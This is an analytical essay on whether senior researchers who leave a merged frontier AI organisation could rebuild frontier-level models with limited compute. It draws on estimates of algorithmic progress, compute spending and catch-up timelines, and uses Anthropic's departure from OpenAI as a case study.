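# Could departing AI researchers rebuild frontier models without frontier compute?

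## The question and what it turns on

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in the world at a given date. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models using very large fleets of specialised chips and a fairly small number of researchers who know how to get results from them. Some proposals for governing AI would have a government merge these companies into one supervised organisation, the consolidated entity. The merger could transfer the data centres to a new owner, but it could not keep every researcher from resigning.

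Suppose a few dozen senior researchers resign and set up together elsewhere. They remember which methods worked, which looked good in small trials and then failed, and what went wrong in the last big training run and how somebody fixed it. They don't have the model weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model), the code, the training data or any data centres. Could they again build models as strong as the best in the world, or would a shortage of chips limit them to weaker models, so that they could pass on ideas at most?

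### How labs build a model, and where the compute goes

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that the score on this task measures how well the raw model compresses the information in text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Labs use the wider term post-training for everything after pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability increasingly come from post-training and from letting models use more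 computing power while they answer, although extra compute in the initial training still helps.

Once the model is ready, the company runs it for its users, and this work, called inference, also takes chips. A lab therefore divides its compute among experiments, inference, and the final training runs that produce the models it releases. Experiments include running small trials, testing new methods, generating artificial training data, and training whole models that never reach the public.

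AI companies spend far more on compute for experiments than for final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only 9.6% going to final training runs. Their report was published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI companies' computing power and how they use it. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. These figures measure spending, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the actual computation.

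The share of compute used for inference varies more from company to company. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A departing team could avoid the cost of serving customers for a while. Its research would still require a good deal of inference, because in reinforcement learning the model has to generate attempts before they can be graded.

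The final training runs of most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations), including reinforcement learning, according to company statements collected in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. A reply there points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions, a chip of the Nvidia H100 class has a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, runs at a quarter of that peak and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then need about 112 million chip-hours and cost roughly $225 million. It would take about fifteen months on 10,000 chips, or four days on Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s. The real figures would be higher because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently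 than pretraining does.

A rich backer could pay for a run of that size. The experiments a team needs to decide what to put into the run cost more, and the size of the run is a poor guide to their cost. OpenAI probably used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for the final run of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI still thinks GPT-5 likely took more compute to develop in total, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute had risen from about $5 billion to about $9 billion in a year.

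### Effective compute

Two labs can spend the same number of operations and get models of very different strength, because one has better methods or better data. A simple formula captures this:

$$E = C \times A$$

Here C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the methods relative to some reference recipe, and E is effective compute, which the model's strength depends on.

Suppose the consolidated entity trains with 10^26 FLOP and its methods set the reference, so that A = 1 and E = 10^26. A departing team has a tenth of the chips and can train with 10^25 FLOP. If its members remember everything and reproduce the methods perfectly, they also have A = 1, so their E is 10^25, ten times short. To match the consolidated entity they need A = 10, which means methods ten times as efficient as the best ones they knew when they left. Perfect recall only keeps them from falling more than ten times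 behind. If they find a method that doubles efficiency and the consolidated entity learns of it, E doubles for both sides and the team is again behind by a factor of ten, which is the compute gap (the factor between the two C's).

Epoch AI estimates that better methods reduce the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a tenfold gap in compute corresponds to about fifteen months of progress, though frontier models also improve during that time.

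The formula simplifies in two ways that matter for the departing team. The first is that it ignores how A depends on C. Nearly all current language models use the Transformer design. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grows with scale. A team limited to small runs gains less from such an innovation and may also misjudge it, because a small trial doesn't show how well it would work in a large run.

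The other complication is that developing better methods also takes compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need compute to test which of their ideas work, and that compute is of no use without researchers to come up with experiments worth running. Tadepalli uses a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, a team with the same labour as its rival and a tenth of the compute improves its methods at about 35% of the rival's pace. The exponents are a modelling choice, and a few dozen people would have less labour than a merged industry, but a shortage of chips clearly lowers C at once and then slows the growth of A.

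How badly it slows A is open to dispute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each took to develop. Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone would be unlikely to slow such progress dramatically, which is encouraging for a small team. But he also found that compute requirements double every year among the innovations that took significant resources.

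### What would count as catching up

People who argue about whether leavers could "rebuild the frontier" often have different results in mind.

The most demanding goal is to match the frontier at the time of release, with a model that ranks among the best in the world. The team has to catch up with a frontier that keeps advancing, which requires the full factor of ten in the formula.

Reaching an earlier frontier level after a delay, such as building in 2028 what the consolidated entity had in 2027, is much easier. This is largely because the same capability takes less compute every year. Epoch AI judged at the end of 2025 that any capability that appeared at the frontier was likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

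The team might instead match the frontier in one narrow domain and trail it elsewhere. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can produce this kind of uneven result. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a small model with 7 billion parameters. The small model came close to R1 on a set of competition mathematics problems, scoring 92.8% against 97.3%, but fell well behind on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, scoring 49.1% against 71.5%.

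The meaning of "sub-frontier" also changes over time. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 in November 2025. A model that scored 156 a year later would be well behind the newest models but still better than what one of the leading labs offered the year before. If the supervisors of the consolidated entity fear a particular capability, such as serious help with an attack on a power grid, the merger only delays a departing team that runs a year behind from reaching it by a year. A steady lag is enough if the supervisors want to keep a lead over everyone else.

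### Compute or people

One view is that compute decides who can build frontier models, and that departing researchers take only ideas with them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes the fullest case for this view, though it discusses Chinese companies and open-model developers, which have roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute, rather than departing researchers. These followers can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or distil the leaders' models, but each approach closes the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders. Invention probably doesn't, because the leaders run more experiments and can pay for the best people. Leaders can also copy followers, and even a follower that understood a leader's new model on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own, during which the leader would keep improving. Distillation does favour followers,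 but the essay's guess is that it reduces the gap severalfold, not tenfold, though a breakthrough could change this.

Unlike those companies, a departing team has the advantage of knowing what the leaders did. This weakens the argument about copying only slightly, because the colleagues who stayed behind know the same things and have the chips.

The opposite view is that a few people carry the methods that make compute productive. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent several years doing technical work at a frontier lab, argues that no recipe for a frontier model exists. Labs bet on settings they cannot fully justify, experiments succeed for reasons nobody understands, and the knowledge of a handful of specific researchers separates frontier labs from average ones. Much of this is tacit knowledge, learned through practice and never fully written down, so a government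 that seized a lab's files would not get it. If the government obtained a finished model, that model would be overtaken within a quarter.

jhallard's best example is Meta, which as of early 2026 had not regained a place beside the top American labs. Chips can hardly explain this. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 give Meta's AI lab the equivalent of about 996,000 H100s, not far below Anthropic's 1.19 million and with wide error bars on both. But Meta had also hired leading researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI, on pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, so the case counts against a simple faith in brilliant individuals too. jhallard puts the difference down to particular combinations of researchers, leaders and mission. If that is right, a group that leaves together has an advantage over one that a company assembles by cheque.

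This position has two weak points when applied to a merger. The first is that in jhallard's scenario, the government pressures one lab and the frontier moves to its competitors, who already have data centres. A merger of all the leading labs would leave no domestic competitors. The second, which jhallard raises, is that labs are trying hard to automate research, and their staff may lose leverage as they succeed. Automated research runs on chips, which the departing team would no longer have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that AI-driven work already took about 12% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026.

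Much of the disagreement is about how far researchers' memory can replace experiments. If a leading lab spends nine-tenths of its research budget finding out what works, people who already know what works might avoid much of that spending. Denain and Wu tested this by checking whether companies that follow the leaders use a larger share of their compute for final training runs than OpenAI does, as they should if the idea is right. MiniMax's share fits the prediction, but Z.ai's does not. Denain and Wu call the result inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the error bars are wide.

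Teams have left leading labs before, beginning with the OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic, but their record is a seriously flawed guide to a forced merger because they could buy or rent chips. Even at the end of 2025, OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute, and the top labs together probably used less than half, according to tentative estimates by Epoch AI. Cloud companies rented out much of the rest, and OpenAI and Anthropic themselves own very little of the hardware they use. The departing researchers who later reached the frontier had both skill and chips, so we can't tell from their success alone how much each contributed. A merger that came with control over chips could shut researchers who leave out of that market. Frontier compute also costs far more than it did. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute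 spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, or about $433 million every four days.

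## How much of a model's strength comes from compute and how much from methods

How strong a model a departing team can build depends on how much methods and compute each contribute, and the best evidence on this is mixed. In a statistical comparison of models released up to early 2025, compute accounted for most of the progress at the frontier. Anthropic attributed progress mostly to methods when it described its own models in December 2026.

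### A comparison of 809 models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses the training compute and test scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. "Secret sauce" is the paper's term for whatever lets one developer get more from the same compute than another, such as private data, better fine-tuning or engineering skill. This is close to what a departing team would take with it. The paper measures a model's strength by its score on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, corrected for lucky guesses.

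They then fitted one equation to all the models:

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon$$

Here y is a model's score and C is its training compute. δ is common to all models released in the same period, ν is common to all models from the same developer, and ε is whatever remains for the individual model. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which suits benchmarks because scores flatten out near 0 and 100%. The estimated coefficient on compute is 0.79, so ten times the compute raises the expected score of a model at 50% to about 69%.

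The equation can also express every other effect as an amount of compute. An effect of size δ is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10 to the power δ/0.79. For models released between July 2024 and March 2025, δ is 0.69 relative to those released before October 2023, so the progress that all developers shared was equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.5. The midpoints of those two periods are about nineteen months apart, so this averages about 3.5-fold a year. But the effect for the period in between is 0.70, which means that in these data the whole shared gain had arrived by the first half of 2024.

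Differences between developers are larger. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as the baseline group of small developers, and Microsoft got about 61 times as much. The same conversion gives roughly 10 times for OpenAI and 9 times for Anthropic, the kind of lab a departing team would come from. But the standard errors for these two are almost as large as the estimates, so the data can't rule out that they had no advantage.

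Microsoft's figure probably makes its methods look better than they are. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions the company's small Phi models as a good example of what synthetic data can do, but the compute used to produce that data isn't counted for the model that trains on it.

Models from the same company also vary in how efficiently they turn compute into test scores. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, after adjusting for developer and release date. Some of this variation is deliberate, since companies tune certain models for particular uses, but some must come from luck and choices that didn't work out, which suggests that a team with excellent know-how could still train a poor model on its first attempt.

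Compute varied by far more than these factors of 41 and 61. The best-scoring model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, at 30.2%, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 84.6%. Estimated training compute rose almost 5,000-fold between the two, and the score rose by 2.5 in log-odds. Compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while the individual model effect subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. By this accounting, the share of the top model's performance that compute explains rose from 77% to 88%. Mertens and colleagues conclude that scale accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, and that developers without superior access to compute are likely to fall behind there.

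Methods contributed much more to the performance of weaker models. The compute needed to score 15% on the benchmark fell 50-fold among the major developers, and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Shared progress and secret sauce contributed about equally to the 50-fold fall. These numbers are encouraging for a departing team that would settle for reproducing an older level of capability.

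### How solid the 88% is

Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. OpenAI and other closed developers rarely publish either number, so for 16 models the researchers used an outside website's estimates, which they describe as substantially uncertain. One of these models is GPT-4.5, estimated at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. If the true figure is a tenth of that, compute's contribution drops from 2.9 to 2.1 but is still the largest part of the gain.

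Mertens and colleagues checked for this problem by dropping the 16 models, which left DeepSeek V3 as the top scorer. Compute still added 1.5 to the log-odds, compared with 0.7 for shared progress. But the check appears to overstate DeepSeek V3's compute. It uses 10^25.8 FLOP, about 17 times Epoch AI's estimate for the model's successor, V3.2-Exp. Mertens and colleagues probably multiplied by the size of the whole network, although DeepSeek V3 is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only a small part of the network on any one token. With a figure near Epoch AI's, compute would add only about 0.5, less than shared progress.

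The main equation assumes that ten times the compute improves log-odds by the same amount for small and large models. When Mertens and colleagues fitted it to just the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times the compute added 0.47 to the log-odds, compared with 0.79 in the main equation, and the effect of the last period was 0.80. With the same conversion, shared progress is worth about 50-fold rather than 7.5-fold. Sixty-one models are too few to estimate that figure precisely, but methods may have counted for much more among large models than the headline figure suggests.

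Compute again explains most of the top models' performance (73 to 75%) on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. Shared progress accounts for an 11-fold gain, and the spread between models from one company widens to 186-fold. Scores on either benchmark are weak evidence of how well models handle long programming tasks or research.

The most serious gap in the data is that they end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of them, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. With the ten included, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

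### What Anthropic disclosed

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a curve of his company's pretraining loss (the score for predicting text, where lower is better) and proposed that labs use it to set common limits on their progress. Kaplan replied on 4 December with the equivalent curve for Anthropic's models. The Chinese news article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026) reports Kaplan's argument that methods have improved so quickly in the past few years that they account for most of the growth in capability, and that total training compute has become a much worse guide than loss to what a model can do. A developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not limit the speed of its research.

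Many of the 2026 Claude models that stayed below that figure used far less, and some advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, drew the same lesson on X. According to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, he attributed a large part of the recent gains to better algorithms, which reach a higher level with the same compute or less.

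Yet Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's clearest evidence that pretraining accounts for only part of a model's strength is that some models with almost the same loss have very different abilities. The scores below are on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

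| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so only losses from the same company are comparable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that the capability scores come from different test configurations. Among OpenAI's models, however, GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining than o1 and o3 but scored below both.

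### How far the two accounts conflict

Mertens and colleagues also use GPT-4.5 as the end point of frontier progress. OpenAI had by then released o1, which scored higher on Anthropic's index despite weaker pretraining. The 88% therefore applies to progress through ever larger pretraining runs, which the leading labs were already supplementing with reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when labs turned to these methods. The 809-model data cover one year of that faster period but do not include the models that probably drove it.

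The two accounts also explain different things. Mertens and colleagues compare models whose compute differs by factors of hundreds or thousands, so compute was bound to explain much of the difference in performance. Kaplan describes capability growth at a company whose successive models mostly stayed below the same ceiling on training compute. If compute per run changes little, it can't account for much of the change in results. Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's essay on software progress, similarly noted in February 2026 that capabilities across the field had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Both findings could be correct, and a team with a hundredth of the frontier's compute would still be at a serious disadvantage.

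Some of the apparent gain from methods in Kaplan's figures may come from compute. Two models with equal pretraining loss may have had different amounts of reinforcement learning, which also uses compute. Anthropic hasn't published compute figures for each model, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the rise from 130 to 140.5 came from better methods and how much from longer reinforcement learning. The ceiling of 10^26 FLOP includes reinforcement learning, so it limits how much extra compute could have been used, but only for the models it covers.

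Vladimir Nesov, the commenter who raised that limit in reply to backslashN, supposes that Fable 5.0, Anthropic's flagship of mid-2026, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He guesses that methods which arrived during 2026 multiply effective compute by about three. Repeating Fable 5.0 with those methods would then take about 10^26 FLOP, and matching its successor, Fable 5.2, would take more. Both inputs are guesses, but the calculation illustrates a departing team's position well. The methods the team remembers reduce the compute needed to repeat the previous frontier model, but matching the newest one would still take more.

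On balance, a departing team has less reason to worry about paying for one large run than the 809-model study implies. Kaplan's disclosure is more recent and comes from inside a leading lab, and the study's assumptions are weakest for the largest models. The team would still need compute for the research behind each improvement. It starts with the recipe as it stood when its members resigned, and that recipe goes out of date as fast as methods improve.

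### How fast methods improve

Until recently, the usual estimate of algorithmic progress was about threefold a year, meaning that each year developers needed a third of the previous year's compute to reach the same level. Anson Ho and colleagues published this estimate in 2024 and summarised the work in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only gains in pretraining. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because so much of the improvement since then has come from methods applied after pretraining.

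Ho and a different group of co-authors arrived at sixfold in December 2025, the figure behind the fifteen months quoted earlier for a tenfold gap. Epoch AI's method was to put models on a single capability scale and to assume that capability equals k times the logarithm of compute, plus a term b for the quality of the methods. To find k, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family share a recipe and differ mostly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, roughly half the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Dividing one by the other and taking the exponential gives

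$$r = e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 family alone implies 4-fold progress a year and the Llama 3.1 family implies 20-fold, a difference Ho and colleagues could not explain. Their full range runs from no progress to 50-fold a year. Tracking the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable raises the central estimate to 9-fold.

Ho's February 2026 essay surveyed existing estimates of algorithmic progress, which ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess, including post-training, was about 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. Ho also argued that the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading, because better data probably account for much of the gain. Labs now filter their text heavily, generate much of it synthetically, and spend billions on data and reinforcement learning environments.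 A departing team would remember how its old lab prepared its data, but would have to make or buy the data again.

Catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability, seems to be faster still. The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. For each of several levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent tester's composite score, Scher drew a trend line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median trend was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

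One critic objected that the result depended largely on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their makers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could beat them with much less compute without having learned much. Scher recalculated without the two models. The weighted average fell to 44-fold, the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic accepted that the objection was wrong.

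The estimates are also uncertain because most of the lines run through fewer than eight models, and their slopes range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, which a single underlying process is unlikely to produce. Developers may tune later models more closely to the benchmarks. Reasoning models also shift some compute from training to answering, so the fall in training compute overstates the fall in total compute. The median of 16-fold is the safer of the two figures because a few extreme lines hardly affect it.

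Catching up is faster than advancing the frontier because a follower knows that the goal is reachable, can often read how somebody reached it, and can distil the stronger model. A departing team would know that the goal is reachable and could learn much of how it was reached, but it could distil the stronger model only if the consolidated entity let outsiders use its models. For the team's planning, a rate between 6-fold and 20-fold therefore seems more sensible than 60-fold.

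### Methods that pay off only at scale

All these estimates treat r as the same for everyone, but many methods are scale-dependent, meaning that they save more compute in larger runs, as the Transformer does relative to the LSTM. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which switching to a mixture of experts might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

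Experiments suggest that such methods produced most of the historical gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find where the improvement came from. They removed refinements from a small, modern Transformer one at a time and found that most improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes improved on the LSTM by a factor of 7.9, well short of the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Even with a generous allowance for methods they hadn't tested, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small runs.

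They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a series of sizes and compared the compute each needed to reach a given loss. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one, which takes more compute. Extended to the scale of 2023 models, their results give a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. Two scale-dependent changes, one of them the move from LSTMs to Transformers, make up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

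The other was a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that favoured bigger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues showed that size and data should grow in proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. The 2020 rule was wrong partly because Kaplan's team derived it from small models, where following it lost little efficiency, but the loss grew with scale. A departing team limited to small trials would risk making the same kind of error.

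The Gundlach study extrapolates boldly, from experiments that stopped at 10^18 FLOP to conclusions at about 10^23, which is still a thousand times short of the largest current runs. It also leaves out post-training and barely covers data. But other researchers have reached similar conclusions using other methods. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also counts many past improvements in pretraining as scale-dependent.

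A team with a tenth of the frontier's compute probably faces only a modest penalty. If the gain in Davidson's hypothetical example rises evenly from 1.1 to 4 with each tenfold increase in compute, a team training at 10^24 FLOP gets a factor of about 3.1, compared with 4 for a rival at 10^25. In another of Davidson's examples, companies measure progress, as they probably do in practice, by how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's larger model. That gives a gain of about 3.3-fold, while the same improvement in methods gives 2.5-fold when measured at last year's smaller scale. A departing team should use the smaller-scale figure for r, and the correction grows the further behind the team is in compute.

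### From a compute gap to months

Let G be the compute gap between the frontier and the team, and r the factor by which methods improve each year. Suppose the team's training compute stays at 1/G of what the frontier uses today. It reaches today's frontier level once better methods have made up the difference, at the time t when r^t = G. Taking logarithms,

$$t = \frac{\ln G}{\ln r}$$

| Yearly progress r | Wait when G = 10 | Wait when G = 100 |
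|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6 | 15 months | 31 months |
| 20 | 9 months | 18 months |
| 60 | 7 months | 13 months |

A hundredfold compute gap takes only twice as long to close as a tenfold one, because progress compounds. The rate of progress, r, matters as much as the size of the gap. A team with a hundredth of the compute catches up sooner at r = 20 than a team with a tenth of it does at r = 3.

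Meanwhile the frontier moves on. If the leaders' training compute grows by a factor g each year, their effective compute grows by r × g. A team whose own compute grows equally fast stays G times behind, and its lag, the age of the frontier model it can match, holds steady at

$$L = \frac{\ln G}{\ln (rg)}$$

With G = 10, r = 6 and g = 4, the lag is about nine months. The value of g is only illustrative. It is close to the 4.1-fold yearly growth that Gundlach and colleagues cite for past notable models, but Kaplan's disclosure suggests that single runs may now be growing more slowly. With no growth at all, the steady lag would be fifteen months. Faster growth at the frontier shortens the lag because the team is ten times behind in both cases, and a tenfold increase takes less time when everyone's compute is growing faster.

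Keeping up with fourfold growth would take a great deal of money and a steady supply of chips. If the team's compute stands still while the leaders' keeps growing, the lag after t years is

$$L(t) = \frac{\ln G + t \ln g}{\ln (rg)}$$

With the same numbers, the team's lag starts at nine months and grows by about five months a year. After two years the team is about nineteen months behind, and after three years it is about two years behind. Its models still improve sixfold a year in effective compute.

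These calculations all assume that the team's methods keep improving as fast as everyone else's, which is the assumption most likely to fail. If the team had to rely on its own discoveries and improved its methods at only 35% of the consolidated entity's pace, as in the model Tadepalli uses, the fifteen months in the table would become about 43. Its lag would also widen by roughly 0.36 years each year instead of holding steady, even with compute growing fourfold on both sides. The team would also get improvements from published papers and open-weight models, so 43 months is probably too long. Fifteen months is probably too short, because the team would have to obtain every improvement the consolidated entity makes, including the ones it keeps secret.

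## Anthropic: a team that left OpenAI and reached the frontier

Anthropic is the clearest case of a departing team building models as strong as any in the world. Its founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. A little over three years later, their best model led a public leaderboard, and in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied for first on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But the founders could raise money and rent chips almost from the start.

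### Who left

OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with a handful of colleagues. Their new project would probably do more research and less product development. Amodei had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-3 was then the most powerful language model in the world. He had also set the company's research direction with Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist.

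The group was small. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counted Amodei, his sister Daniela, who had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, and at least nine other former employees. Guo, Ao and colleagues write in *Anthropic*, a profile of the company, that 14 people eventually followed Amodei.

They had worked on the right things, though. Tom Brown was the lead author of the GPT-3 paper. Jared Kaplan had led the 2020 study of how performance improves with model size, data and compute, and Sam McCandlish ran a team on the same subject, according to an OpenAI staff list. Amodei later said that the group had believed models would keep getting better, with almost no end, as developers put in more compute. That belief is only useful to people who can get chips. The group also believed that scale alone would not give models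 good values.

The founders have also stayed together. The Amodeis and five other co-founders will jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale.

### The price of entry in 2021

Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 in its first large funding round, led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Anthropic (2021) planned to spend the money on compute-intensive research. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) put the sum at 6.5 times the average for a round of this kind. The money was more than enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-3.

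GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. Mertens and colleagues estimate training compute by multiplying parameters by tokens by six, which gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3. The usual chip at the time was Nvidia's V100, with a peak of about 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second. At a quarter of that peak, the run would take about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly four months on a thousand chips. If a V100 cost between $1.50 and $3 an hour to rent, the run would cost between $4 million and $8 million.

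Experiments would have cost more than the final run. If that run took 9.6% of research compute, the share that Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI in 2024, the whole research programme would have needed $44 million to $88 million of compute, which the first funding round could cover. The founders had also seen the results of many of the necessary experiments at OpenAI, which had paid for them.

The same arithmetic gives a very different answer for 2026, even for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Most Claude models that year were trained with less compute than that.

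| | GPT-3's scale in 2021 | 10^26 FLOP in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the final run | $4–8 million | about $225 million |
| Research compute, if the final run is 9.6% of it | $44–88 million | about $2.3 billion |
| Final runs that $124 million would buy | 15 to 30 | about half of one |

A new company in 2026 would also face rivals with budgets far larger than $2.3 billion. OpenAI spent $16 billion on compute in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic's entire first funding round would have paid for two days of compute. Some of the start-ups of 2024 to 2026 raised billions at the outset, so the higher price has not kept every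 new company out.

Anthropic started a long way behind OpenAI. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, eight times as much as Anthropic raised in its first round. If compute was roughly proportional to money, the compute gap was close to tenfold. This estimate is crude because neither company has published how many chips it had in 2021.

Anthropic narrowed the gap mainly by raising more money. In April 2022, when it had about 40 staff, it announced a $580 million second round for large-scale experimental infrastructure. Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round, and FTX collapsed that November. If the founders had sought the money a few months later, they would have needed another backer.

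Anthropic needed the second round because the cost of training a frontier model was rising so quickly. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later put the cost at more than $100 million. Anthropic's first round could have paid for several GPT-3s but hardly for one GPT-4. With that money alone, the team would probably have built a model that was excellent by the standards of the 2020 frontier.

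### Chips from Google and Amazon

Anthropic rented its computers. It had worked with Google since its founding in 2021, according to Google Cloud's *Google Announces Expansion of AI Partnership with Anthropic* (2023). In February 2023, Google Cloud announced plans to build large clusters of graphics processors and TPUs, Google's own AI chips, for Anthropic to train and run its models (Google Cloud, 2023). By November 2023, Anthropic had built one of the industry's largest clusters on Google's software for managing many machines (Google Cloud, 2023). Google also invested $300 million for a reported 10% of the company, according to Meyer's *Amazon has good reason to become Anthropic’s new AI BFF* (2023). In May 2023, Anthropic raised another $450 million from investors including Google.

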